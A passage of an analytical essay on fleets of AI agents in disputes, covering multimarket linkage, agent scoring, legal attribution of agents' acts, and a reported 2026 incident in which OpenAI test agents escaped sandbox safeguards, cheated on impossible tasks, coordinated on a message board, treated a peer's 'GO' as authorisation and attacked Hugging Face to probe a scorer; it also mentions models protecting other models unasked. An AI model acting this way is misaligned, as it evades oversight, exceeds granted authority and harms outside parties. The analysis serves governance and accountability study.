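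These powers make it easier for A to carry out a peace agreement, but they also make it harder for B to trust that A will keep to it. A state that disbands its army needs months or years to rebuild it, so disarmament is some evidence of good intentions. If A promises to shut down the agent that locked B out, A can keep a copy and restart it in seconds. B then worries less that A's agents will disobey A than that A will change its mind. Fearon's commitment problem remains, but it now concerns the principal rather than the members of the group.

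All of this assumes that the agents have no goals of their own that a settlement could threaten. The experiments in which models acted unasked to protect other models give some reason to doubt that assumption. If A agreed to delete the data agent as part of a settlement, and other agents in the fleet worked to prevent the deletion, they would be much more like a faction that stands to lose from the settlement and has some power to obstruct it. The research on veto players and sabotage would then apply almost directly.

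For now, people are more likely than agents to hold out against a settlement. A sales director with a target to meet, or a lawyer who has spent six months preparing the case, has a stake in how the dispute ends and can instruct many agents. If A signs a settlement and part of its fleet keeps fighting, B should ask which department those agents work for, because someone there may have told them to continue.

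## The comparison with firms that meet in many markets

Research on rebel movements explains what goes wrong when one side of a conflict is divided, while economists have studied what a firm with many units gains by acting as one towards a rival. Two airlines, for example, may compete on a thousand routes, a situation economists call *multimarket contact*. If one cuts its fare on a single route, the other can respond there or on any of the other 999.

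*Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) works out when meeting in many markets helps firms to cooperate. The same mathematics applies whether cooperation means rival airlines keeping fares high or, as it might between A and B, delivering a complete data feed and paying for it on time.

### Pooling two dealings

A breach usually pays at once and costs later. If A withholds a payment, it keeps the money this month, but B stops cooperating and A loses the benefit in every month that follows. Let *g* be the one-time gain, *l* the monthly loss afterwards, and *δ* the *discount factor*, which is what 1 due next month is worth today. It is below 1 because A would rather have money sooner, and because the relationship may end before next month. If B never cooperates again, the losses are worth *lδ* + *lδ*² + *lδ*³ and so on, which adds up to *lδ*/(1 − *δ*). A therefore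 has no reason to breach if

*g* ≤ *lδ*/(1 − *δ*).

With a monthly discount factor of 0.5, a loss that recurs every month from next month on is equivalent to losing one month's amount today. Suppose that A gains 4 by breaching the data contract but then loses 2 a month, and gains 2 by breaching the agreement on server purchases but then loses 6 a month. The figures are the same for B.

| | Gain from breach | Value of later losses | Does cooperation hold? |
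|---|---|---|---|
| Data contract alone | 4 | 2 | No |
| Server purchases alone | 2 | 6 | Yes |
| Both, linked | 6 | 8 | Yes, in both |

*Linkage* means making conduct in one dealing depend on what happened in another dealing with the same party. If B responds to a breach in either dealing by ending cooperation in both, A has no reason to breach only one. Breaching both gains A 6 and loses it 8, so A keeps to both. In the server purchases, the loss from a breach exceeds the gain by 4, which more than covers the shortfall of 2 in the data contract.

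The drawback of linkage is that a breach in either dealing, or something B mistakes for a breach, ends both. Without linkage, the server purchases would have continued despite any quarrel over data.

Linkage also helps only when the discount factor is between about 0.43 and 0.67. The linked pair holds from the lower figure, and the data contract holds by itself from the higher one. The server purchases hold by themselves from 0.25, so above 0.67 both hold without linkage, and linking them adds only risk. Agents that expect to keep dealing with each other every day for years may well have discount factors that high.

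Between 0.25 and 0.43, linkage does harm. At 0.4, A gains 6 by breaching both dealings and loses only 5.3, so it breaches both, although the server purchases would have held on their own. Montez, Laferrière and colleagues (2021) warn in *Multigame contact and cooperation* that a casual reader of the earlier literature could miss this danger.

### When linkage adds nothing

Now suppose that A and B have 50 identical data contracts. Breaching all of them gains A 200 and loses it 100, so linking them deters breach no better than leaving them separate. Bernheim and Whinston call this the *irrelevance result*. Linking a fleet's dealings with B can add deterrence only if the dealings differ, so that some where a breach would lose A more than it gains can offset others where it would gain A more than it loses.

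The markets may differ only in how often the parties meet. *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (Thomas 1998) considers two sellers of the same product who could each take the whole market by undercutting the other. They can keep prices high if the discount factor is at least 0.5. In a market where they meet half as often, they need about 0.71. If they link the two markets, 0.62 is enough for both. A could similarly use a monthly order to help sustain cooperation on a contract renewed every second month.

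The irrelevance result assumes that the firms are alike, that the markets are alike, and that each firm can see exactly what the other did. It also assumes that each extra dollar of profit matters as much to the decision-maker as the one before. *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion* (Spagnolo, 1999) drops this last assumption, because taxes and managers' pay can make each extra dollar matter less. Meeting in several markets then helps firms collude even when the markets are identical.

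An operator could produce this effect accidentally through the way it scores an agent. Suppose one agent handles two identical dealings, and a breach in each gains 4 and loses 3. Breaching both gains 8 and loses 6, so linkage does not deter the agent. But if the agent's score counts the first 4 of any month's extra gain in full and the rest at a quarter, breaching both gains only 5 and still loses 6, so the agent keeps to both dealings.

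Each side must also have enough surplus in one dealing to cover any shortfall in the other. If A is the more tempted side in both dealings, it has no such surplus, and B's surplus cannot make up for A's shortfall. Eizenberg, Shilian and Blanga (2021), in *Estimating the Potential Effect of Multi-Market Contact on the Intensity of Competition*, call the favourable case "symmetric positioning", in which one firm is easier to restrain in the first market and the other firm is easier to restrain in the second.

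### Evidence from airlines, hummus and laboratories

Most of the evidence comes from airlines. Evans and Kessides (1994), in *Living by the "Golden Rule"*, found that fares on the 1,000 largest domestic routes in the United States were higher where the competing airlines also competed on many other routes. Industry experts described a golden rule that an airline does not start a price war on one route because its rivals might retaliate on others.

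Ciliberto and Williams (2010), in *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?*, repeated the test with data from 2006 to 2008. They compared a route at the 25th percentile of multimarket contact with one at the 75th. Evans and Kessides's estimate implied that fares on the second route would be about 5% higher. The newer data gave a difference of 3%, or about $7 on the average one-way fare of $223.

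But airlines choose their routes, so something else might raise both contact and fares. Ciliberto and Williams corrected for this using the number of airport gates each airline leased. Leases often run for more than ten years, so an airline can't change them in response to this quarter's demand. The estimated effect then rose to between 6.5% and 8.5%.

The result depends on which routes are included. When Ciliberto and Williams extended the original method to all 6,366 markets, contact appeared to lower fares. The method gives routes with a single airline a contact score of zero, and those routes are expensive for a reason unrelated to contact. Without those routes, contact appeared to raise fares by less than 1%.

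Ciliberto and Williams also estimated how much each pair of airlines cooperated. JetBlue and Frontier, which met in two markets, did not cooperate at all. Delta and US Airways, which met in 1,150, cooperated almost perfectly.

The evidence from mergers is less clear. Orchinik and Remer (2023) found that the added contact from four US airline mergers raised prices on many routes where the merging airlines had not competed with each other. But *Airline Competition* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, estimates that fares including fees were lower in 2024 than in 2007, despite a wave of mergers in between. Very cheap airlines gained market share over that period. An entrant that meets the established airlines on few routes has little to lose from retaliation elsewhere.

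Eizenberg and colleagues found little scope for the effect in Israeli supermarkets, where the same two firms lead the markets for packaged hummus and instant coffee. They estimated demand from 43 months of sales data and calculated that linking the two markets made little difference to how high prices could go. One likely reason is that the markets lacked the kind of asymmetry that makes linkage useful, where shoppers prefer one firm's hummus and the other firm's coffee. The method measures only what linkage makes possible, and firms that could keep prices high may still compete.

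Laboratory experiments come closer to the situation of two agents deciding whether to keep a bargain, and their results are worse for the theory. Montez and colleagues had 436 people play two repeated prisoner's dilemmas at once, either both with the same partner or each with a different one. In one game, defecting against a cooperative partner raised a player's payoff from 135 to 216, and in the other only from 135 to 144. The theory predicted that, with a 50% chance of another round, having the same partner in both games would make cooperation possible in the first as well as the second, but average cooperation was no higher than with different partners.

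The players did link the games. After cooperating in both games and meeting one defection, 25% of players with a single partner defected in both games in the next round, compared with 15% of those with two partners. Linkage produced more pairs who cooperated in both games and more who cooperated in neither, and these effects cancelled out.

Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe (2025), in *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games*, added a group that played only one game. Among their 316 students, those who played only the more rewarding game cooperated 79% of the time, compared with 61% for those who played it alongside a second game with the same partner. Cooperation was about as low when students had a different partner for each game, so the drop may come mainly from having to handle two games at once. A fleet might avoid this by assigning a separate agent to each dealing.

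Inconsistent punishment could be a bigger problem for fleets. Laferrière, Montez and colleagues (2025), in *Interplay of Cooperation and Coordination in Indefinitely Repeated Games*, combined a prisoner's dilemma with a game in which both players do best by choosing the same risky option. Playing both games with one partner could lower cooperation, coordination and earnings. Many players punished a defection only in the game where it occurred, which was too weak to deter it, while others occasionally punished across games and disrupted play in both. A fleet could do as badly if only some of its agents retaliated for one another, because it would suffer most of the harm from linking its interactions but gain little deterrence.

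### Getting the units to act for the whole firm

The theory assumes that each firm has a single decision-maker, but in practice a unit's manager decides whether to start a price war and may not care what happens to the firm's other units. Golden and Ma (2003), in *Mutual Forbearance*, relate restraint between rivals to how well a firm integrates its units and how it rewards their managers.

Suppose B links the two dealings, but A scores each agent only on its own dealing. If the data agent breaches, it gains 4 and loses 2 on its contract, so its score rises by 2. The breach also loses 6 on the server purchases, but that loss counts against the purchasing agent. A's scoring therefore rewards the data agent for a breach that leaves A 4 worse off overall.

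Separate rewards also weaken A's threats. If B breaches the data contract, the purchasing agent must give up a profitable relationship to carry out the linked threat, even though the dispute does not affect its score. It will probably keep buying servers. If B expects this, the threat of losing server sales will not deter it from withholding data.

Rossetti and colleagues found something similar in simulations. Players that learned to handle both games together cooperated more with a single partner. When players adjusted their play in each game without considering the effect on the other game, cooperation fell, sometimes below the level of players with only one game. Agents that A trains and scores separately would learn much like the players that treated each game separately.

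A could instead give all its agents one fleet-wide objective. The data agent would then count the full loss of 8 and keep the contract, and the purchasing agent would have a reason to carry out the threat. But the objective would add up the results of 50 dealings. A could tell very little from the total about how well any one agent did its job, and a lazy agent could benefit from the work of the rest.

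A mixed score may be enough. If the data agent's score includes a fraction *w* of the server purchases, a breach gains it 4 and loses it 2 + 6*w*, so it keeps the contract once *w* reaches one third. The agent can still get most of its score from its own work.

Integration matters because an agent can't take account of dealings it doesn't know about. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Integrating the Enterprise* describes companies whose managers saw little reason to share knowledge after the company gave their units more autonomy, particularly when it judged them mainly on their own unit's results. A can solve part of this problem more easily than a company of people can, by having software record every breach. But the purchasing agent must also know what the record means for its own orders, or the fleet will retaliate as inconsistently as the players in the experiments.

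Head offices sometimes limit what their units may do instead of changing the units' goals. Metin Sengul and Javier Gimeno studied the majority-owned subsidiaries of business groups in France between 1997 and 2004. The more a subsidiary's group met the same rivals in other markets, the less freedom the subsidiary had to commit resources. Competition also tended to be milder when groups met in more markets, especially where head office had imposed tighter limits. Boston College (2014), where Sengul taught, reported that companies sometimes knowingly gave up profits to avoid upsetting competitors.

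The method also works well for agents, although they are not separate legal entities as subsidiaries are. A could keep scoring the data agent on its own contract but cap the payment the agent may withhold from B without approval. Software can enforce the cap, so A doesn't have to watch the agent or change its goals. The cap will sometimes make the agent miss a good bargain.

Such limits restrain A's agents without making them fight for one another. They stop the data agent from starting a damaging quarrel but give the purchasing agent no reason to punish B. An operator that mainly wants to avoid trouble should therefore prefer limits. A shared objective makes more sense if B is likely to cheat in dealings where A has no good response and A is willing to risk its other dealings with B to stop the cheating.

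### Peace at the customers' expense

Economists call the airlines' restraint *tacit collusion*, because the airlines keep fares high without an explicit agreement, and passengers pay the higher fares. According to Ciliberto and Williams, American law prohibits cartels outright, while courts examine practices that resemble tacit collusion case by case. Thomas, who worked at the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce those laws, notes that firms might enter new markets in the hope of colluding more effectively. A fleet could do this easily, since A can open a new dealing with B in minutes.

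The main weakness of the comparison is that the theory treats a breach as a loss to both firms and leaves out everyone else. When A pays B's invoices and B delivers the data, both gain and no one else has to lose. But if A and B also sell competing software, their agents might learn not to undercut each other, and customers would pay more. The condition for cooperation is the same in both cases, so an operator can't use it to tell whether its agents' cooperation harms others.

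Dividing up customers is an especially tempting way to avoid a fight. *Collusion at the Extensive Margin* (Byford and Gans, 2014) extends Bernheim and Whinston's model to firms that can enter and leave markets, and shows that firms can collude by staying out of each other's territory. If both fleets recognise a dividing line, such as a national border, they may avoid fighting over customers, but the customers on each side then have one fewer seller to choose from.

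A fleet-wide objective makes this risk greater. If A scores every agent on the fleet's total profit, a sales agent has a reason to avoid undercutting B wherever B could retaliate against another of A's agents, even if nobody at A suggests it. A can reduce the risk by limiting which dealings its agents may link. It could let them suspend server orders until B delivers the data it owes, but forbid them to make their prices to customers depend on how B behaves.

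## When an agent's act counts as its principal's

Limits on what A's agents may do help B only if somebody pays when an agent exceeds them. Suppose A tells its data agent to download this month's feed by Friday, as the contract allows. B's export tool is slow, so the agent opens hundreds of connections at once, and the load corrupts B's database. Repairs cost B 30. Nobody at A ordered or knew about this. If the law treats the damage as A's act, B can claim the 30 from A, which has the money to pay. If not, B is left with the loss, because the agent is software and can't pay.

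States and companies can act only through others, so lawyers have long had rules for deciding such cases. Those rules lead to different answers about the database.

### Rules for states

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed its articles on when a state is responsible for a wrongful act. Under these articles, a state is responsible for the conduct of its *organs*, such as its army and ministries, even if an official disobeys orders while acting in an official capacity. It is responsible for the conduct of other people if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

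If the data agent is like an organ of A, A is responsible. The agent used A's login to do A's work, and it makes no difference that A didn't want B's database to fail. If the agent is more like an armed group that a state supports, A's responsibility depends on how much control A had, and international courts have disagreed about how much is enough.

The International Court of Justice set a strict test in *Nicaragua* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held that this support did not make the United States responsible for the contras' crimes, because nobody had proved that it had *effective control* of the operations in which the contras committed them. The United States was responsible only for its own conduct, such as arming the contras and laying mines in Nicaraguan harbours.

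In *Tadić* (1999), appeals judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found that test too strict for organised armed groups. They required only *overall control*, which a state has if it finances or equips a group and also helps plan or coordinate its military activity, even if it doesn't order each operation. For an individual or an unorganised group, the judges still required specific instructions or later approval. In a 2007 case about genocide in Bosnia, the International Court of Justice kept the effective control test because it thought overall control stretched a state's responsibility too far beyond the state's own conduct.

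Under the effective control test, B would probably lose, because A set a goal and a deadline but did not direct the agent to open hundreds of connections. Under the overall control test, B could argue that A's fleet is an organised group that A pays for, equips and coordinates. The same damage might therefore count as A's act if the agent belonged to a coordinated fleet, but not if it worked alone.

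The effective control test also favors principals who give vague orders. If A tells its agents to get results and never reads their logs, B will struggle to prove that A directed anything. The overall control test removes that advantage, but it may make A pay for damage it had no practical way to prevent.

Whether A adopts its agent's act depends on what A does afterward. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice found that the seizure was not Iran's act at first, but became so when the country's leaders endorsed it and decided to keep the hostages. Similarly, A does not adopt the damage by admitting that its agent caused it. A would adopt it if A learned that B's database was down and told the agent to keep it down until B lowered its prices.

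The control tests suit groups like the contras, which had their own members and their own reasons to fight. An agent that A started and equipped, and can stop within seconds, looks much more like an organ of A. The control tests matter more if A's agent passes part of the job to someone else's agent.

### Rules for employers and other principals

American courts have a separate set of rules for private principals, which the American Law Institute summarises in its *Restatement of Agency*. Kolt (2026) applies these rules to AI in *Governing AI Agents*. Under the Restatement's definition of agency, which Kolt quotes, both sides must agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under its control. Software can't legally agree to anything, and the Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of whoever uses them. The rules on human agents therefore apply to A's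 data agent only by analogy.

An agent has *actual authority* if it reasonably believes, from what its principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to act as it does. A clearly authorised the download but did not specify the number of connections. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user does not specify which sites the agent may use, when it must ask for permission or whether it may delegate the work. A human employee would fill such gaps from experience of the trade. AI agents fill them less predictably, and it is unclear what would count as a reasonable belief for a language model.

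*Apparent authority* depends on what B reasonably believes because of something A did. If A presents an agent to B as its buyer, and the agent agrees to pay more than A secretly authorized, A must still pay the agreed price. The rule protects B when B relies on a deal, but B relied on nothing when the connections flooded in. Courts may still refuse to let a company deny responsibility for its software's actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

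Under *ratification*, an agent's act counts as its principal's if the principal approves it afterwards or knowingly keeps its benefits. If A finds out how the agent obtained the feed and uses the data anyway, B can argue that A has ratified the download.

B's best argument probably comes from the law on employees. Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit within the scope of their jobs, even if the employer forbade the conduct. An act falls outside that scope if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. The data agent was trying to deliver A's feed on time, so its act seems to fall within scope. If it had used B's servers to mine cryptocurrency for itself, A would have a better defence.

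B can also avoid the question of attribution by arguing that A was careless in choosing, supervising or controlling the agent. B would then have to show that a sensible operator would have capped the number of connections. Kolt doubts that the usual ways of managing an agent, such as rewards, monitoring and penalties, will work well on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. This makes it harder to say what careful supervision requires, especially when 50 agents send thousands of requests a minute, too many for a manager to review.

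These rules differ in what B has to prove. B needs A's prompts and logs to show effective control or actual authority, but may need little more than the account name and the nature of the request to show that the agent was doing A's work.

The choice of rule affects how careful A will be. Suppose a cap on connections would cost A 1 and prevent a 10% chance of damage of 30. The cap is worth buying because it prevents an average loss of 3. But if B could prove the necessary instructions in only one case out of five, A would expect to pay only 0.6 without the cap, which is less than the cap costs, so A would not buy it. A would buy it if it had to pay whenever its agent caused damage in the course of its work. This is a strong reason to prefer the employee rule for ordinary commercial fleets.

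### Thin and thick identity

B can't use any of these rules unless it knows whose agent caused the damage. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call a link between an AI's act and a human principal *thin identity*. They compare it to the rules that make banks check who their customers are. *Thick identity*, which is harder to establish, means picking out a unit of one or more AI systems with stable, coherent goals, so that the law can hold that unit itself liable.

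Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identity is not enough, because a principal can train and instruct its agents carefully and still fail to foresee what they do. They imagine a Wal-Mart employee who commits several murders in a legal system that can punish only Wal-Mart. The employee is the person best able to prevent the murders but has no legal reason to do so.

Punishing an AI works only if the punishment reaches whatever has the goals. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, nothing deters Betty. If both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will willingly confess to everything while Betty keeps misbehaving. The law should therefore treat the twins as two agents if Betty doesn't care about Anna, and as one if either twin's success satisfies both.

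A's scoring rules could produce either case, because a penalty on the purchasing agent matters to the data agent only if A scores both agents on the fleet's total. This gives the AI side's internal structure more weight than Goldstein's paper on war did.

### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity, the *algorithmic corporation* or A-corp, to supply both kinds of identity. It is owned by identifiable people and run by AIs, and it can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A managing AI holds a master key and issues limited tokens to other AIs. One token might let an agent inspect network settings, and another might let it spend up to $100. A bank or supplier checks the token and doesn't need to know which copy of which model presented it.

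The A-corp could not argue that one of its agents had exceeded its authority, because the agent would not legally exist apart from the A-corp. B would no longer have to work out what A's instructions meant. If the data agent acted in the A-corp's name, the A-corp would owe B the 30.

The owners would normally lose only what they had invested. Arbel and colleagues would let courts make the owners pay more if, for example, they gave the A-corp too little money, ordered the wrongdoing or negligently created the AI that caused the harm. If A put all 50 agents into one A-corp with assets of 100, B could collect its 30. But if A gave each agent its own A-corp with assets of 2, B could collect only 2 unless a court made A pay the rest. Arbel and colleagues expect registration and capital costs to discourage such splitting, but A could still partly choose whether its fleet is legally one party or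 50.

### Whether owning resources would make an A-corp coherent

The A-corp provides thin identity through a register of owners. The argument that it would also provide thick identity is more ambitious. Whatever an AI's goals are, it needs money and computing power. The AI that manages an A-corp will therefore give broad powers only to AIs that share its goals, and it will audit the rest, because a disloyal one could spend the A-corp's resources on something else or commit offences for which the A-corp would pay. Some managers will do this badly, and their A-corps will lose money to better-run competitors until they cannot pay for computing power. The A-corps that survive should be those that pursue consistent goals, and they will avoid causing harm if they have to pay damages for it.

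The argument about managers assumes part of its conclusion. A manager protects resources for the future only if it has lasting goals, and owning property won't give such goals to a manager that lacks them. The argument from competition avoids this problem because it requires only that wasteful A-corps fail.

But competition removes only waste that an A-corp can't afford. Suppose an A-corp earns 100 a month, has costs of 90 and loses another 3 because some of its agents pursue other ends. It still makes a profit of 7 and survives. A wealthy owner could keep an even worse one going. Human companies have faced the same pressure for centuries, and many still have departments that quarrel and managers who profit from fights that cost the company money.

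Arbel and colleagues accept that lower-level AIs may not share the manager's goals, but expect them to have less power over what the A-corp does. That is more reassuring about large contracts than about accidents, because the data agent needed only permission to download a file to cause damage worth 30.

Certificates also work better for deals than for attacks. A supplier can refuse an order that lacks a valid token, but an agent that breaks into a system presents no token. Arbel and colleagues write that without the certificate, the A-corp has legally "done nothing". B would need other evidence to connect the break-in to A, such as logs from the company that rented out the computing power.

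### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known attack by a company's own agents shows how difficult attribution can be. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents while testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately, but OpenAI's safeguards failed to keep them apart or off the internet.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, organizations that study AI risks, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased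 research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They had worked out how to cheat, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them. They hoped to learn how the scorer worked by attacking Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the scorer OpenAI used did not check how agents had obtained their answers, so the attack gained them nothing.

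While it was active, one coordinator issued about 10% of all assignments on the board, and agents that took on its assignments often passed parts to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with that coordinator. The agents also developed signals such as HOLD and VETO. When one agent asked the others to hold while it prepared to copy data, they waited for its permission to continue.

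The agents were not fully organised. Some blocked each other's work and ignored requests to pause. Others read the board, called the attack unethical and left. But once the attack gathered pace, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined it.

One agent hesitated because its instructions did not cover an outside company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. In law, an agent's authority must come from its principal, so the message authorised nothing. But OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents, and it believes this training led to the unauthorised communication. Hugging Face could therefore argue that OpenAI had taught its agents to accept such messages.

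### Finding the principal

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in and that the company had reported the attack to law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI publicly identified itself five days later.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. In Frazier, Salib and Patja (2026), *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications*, Salib says that Hugging Face told OpenAI that OpenAI was the source. OpenAI writes that its own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and that its staff made the connection the next day and notified Hugging Face. OpenAI's version fits better with Hugging Face's statement that it did not know which model was involved, though the public disclosure may have helped OpenAI recognise its agents.

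Forlini (2026) reports in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* that OpenAI used 3 million hours of processor time, worth an estimated $4 million to $15 million, to investigate what its own agents had done. A smaller operator might be unable to trace its agents at all.

Forlini also notes that the law does not yet settle whether such agents are entities in their own right or an extension of the company. The tests produce mixed results. OpenAI started the agents, paid for their computing power and could shut them down, so they resemble organs of the company. But it did not direct the attack, which rules out effective control. Overall control is doubtful too, because OpenAI did not help plan or coordinate the attack and did not know the group existed. It acknowledged the attack but did not adopt it, since its staff repeatedly said that the agents had acted in ways the company did not intend.

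The employee rule is harder to apply. The agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set, but they cheated, which defeated OpenAI's purpose of measuring their skill. Some had given up on their own tasks and were working only for the group, which looks more like an independent course of conduct.

A criminal case would also raise the question of knowledge. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert interviewed in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, said that hacking is an offence only if done knowingly. Several agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. Courts generally treat what employees know about their work as known to their employer, but it is unclear whether they would do the same with a model's written reasoning.

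Hugging Face's simplest claim against OpenAI would be for carelessness, because it would not need to show that the attack was OpenAI's act. OpenAI admits that an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May, and that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp its significance. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, calls the story of machines gone rogue a distraction from the real problem. She has a point about attribution, because a company can be responsible for failing to supervise its agents even if it never wanted what they did.

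### What the companies did next

Hugging Face treated OpenAI as the responsible party without waiting for a court ruling. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CBS News (*Transcript*, 2026) that engineers had built an autonomous system and made mistakes, and that companies should be accountable for the agents they create. He did not accuse OpenAI of attacking on purpose.

After meeting OpenAI executives, Delangue publicly asked the company on 25 July to release the records of what its agents did and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for building cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* notes that this was neither a lawsuit nor a demand for cash.

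OpenAI isolated the research model, delayed some of its training and published a technical report. It also gave Wijk and colleagues more than a thousand full transcripts, which partly met the first request. Its August account does not mention the $100 million, a public release of all the records or a settlement with Hugging Face.

Judged by the five conditions for a unitary belligerent, the agents had a common cause and coordinated their actions, but their principal had not decided to fight. The dispute spread from agent to agent, and only about 700 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test took part. OpenAI used other agents to investigate the attack. Wijk and colleagues also relied on an agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

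The attacking group could not have made peace with Hugging Face on its own. By the morning of 12 July, all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified had stopped running, and the attack was fading. When Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it, it could negotiate only with OpenAI.

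## Whether to punish the whole fleet for one agent's offence

A company in Hugging Face's position can refuse to deal with any agent of the principal whose agents attacked it, without working out which ones were responsible. B would do this if it answered the data agent's lockout by closing all 50 of its dealings with A.

This reply imposes common liability. It also largely creates a common cause, because every agent now needs B to relent, and a common peace, because one agreement between A and B would reopen all 50 dealings. B now faces one opponent, and A could not have prevented this by organising its fleet differently.

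### Two ways to keep the peace between groups

Fearon and Laitin (1996) observed in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* that ethnic groups live in peace far more often than they fight. They wanted to know what stops quarrels between individuals from becoming quarrels between groups.

Their model has two groups. In each period, every person plays a prisoner's dilemma with a random partner from either group. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets more than 1 and the partner gets less than 0. People know how members of their own group have behaved, including towards outsiders, but they cannot tell one outsider from another. Someone cheated by an outsider therefore knows which group to blame but not which member.

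Cooperation between groups can survive in two ways. In a *spiral equilibrium*, everyone expects one person's offence to end cooperation between the groups, so nobody wants to commit it. In an *in-group policing equilibrium*, the victim's group ignores the offence and keeps cooperating because it expects the offender's group to find and punish the culprit.

Each works only under certain conditions, which are easiest to see if punishment is permanent. Let *g* be what a cheat gains at once, *q* the share of meetings that are with the other group, and *δ* the discount factor. In a spiral, the cheat loses the benefit of cooperation in a share *q* of all later meetings, so the threat deters if

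*g* ≤ *qδ*/(1 − *δ*).

Under in-group policing, the cheat loses the benefit in meetings with their own group instead, and the condition becomes

*g* ≤ (1 − *q*)*δ*/(1 − *δ*).

If *δ* is 0.9 and the gain from cheating is 2, the spiral deters cheating only if at least 22% of meetings are with the other group, while policing deters it only if at most 78% are. Groups that rarely meet have little to lose from a spiral, so they need to police their own members. When most meetings are with the other group, a spiral would do much more harm, but each group has less to threaten its own members with.

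The same reasoning applies to any number of groups of any size. If 50 people live among 950 others and everyone meets at random, about 95% of the small group's meetings are with outsiders, compared with about 5% of the large group's. With the figures above, a spiral deters only the small group, and policing deters only the large one. A small supplier that depends on A may therefore behave well for fear of losing all of A's business, while A needs some other reason to treat the supplier well.

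People can also belong to several groups at once, and who gets drawn into a dispute depends on which membership the other side treats as relevant. Similarly, A's purchasing agent belongs to A but also runs on a particular developer's model. If B blocks agents by operator, it cuts off A. If B blocks them by model, it also cuts off every other company that uses the model, and perhaps some of B's own agents.

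### What changes when the group is a fleet

The model's assumptions about information fit B's position quite well, at least if all of A's agents share an account. If each had its own account, B could block just the data agent. But A could then start a copy under a new name within minutes, so blocking one agent may do A almost no harm. The best argument for a wider sanction is that B has to take away something A can't replace by copying an agent.

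In-group policing should be easier for an operator than for a village. A doesn't need its other agents to shun the offender, since it can revoke the agent's permissions or mark down its score. If the data agent gains 4 from a breach and A notices half of all breaches, a penalty above 8 is enough to deter it, provided the agent's training or scoring makes the penalty affect its choices. A can also correct the instruction that caused the breach, which a village can't do.

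Policing requires B to keep delivering servers while A deals with the data agent. B usually can't see whether A is doing anything. If B stops believing that A punishes or repairs its agents, the policing equilibrium collapses, even if A has dealt with every offender.

### What mistakes cost

The threat of a spiral does no harm unless someone carries it out. But in practice B will sometimes see a breach that A did not intend, such as a payment that arrives late because a bank was closed.

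Suppose each of the 50 dealings has a 1% chance per month of an apparent breach, independently of the others. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup> = 39.5%.

If any breach closes all 50 dealings, B and A lose about 20 dealings on average in the first month. If each breach closes only the dealing in which it occurs, they lose 0.5. The wider sanction would be worth having only if it saved more than 19 dealings a month that deliberate cheating would otherwise have destroyed. Very few commercial relationships involve that much cheating, and B would probably leave one that did.

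Linking the dealings does more damage over time. If B never reopens anything, the chance that the linked dealings survive a year is about 0.2%, whereas about 6 of the 50 would close if they were separate. If every closure lasts three months, linked dealings are closed 54% of the time and separate ones 3%. Linking can make both sides keep bargains they would otherwise break, but that gain must be large to make up for these losses.

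B could wait for three apparent breaches in the same month before it closes everything, which would cut the chance of a mistaken fleet-wide closure from 39.5% to 1.4%. But A could then cheat in two dealings a month without risking the rest. The calculation also fails if the mistakes have a common cause, such as a faulty update to A's payment software that makes 50 invoices late on the same day.

Retaliation can keep a fight going long after the mistake that started it. *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) models two groups whose members act in turn. Each member sees only a signal of what the other side last did, and a friendly act sometimes looks hostile. One group might also consist entirely of aggressors, who are always hostile. A normal member who sees hostility retaliates, the other side does the same, and soon nobody knows who started the fight.

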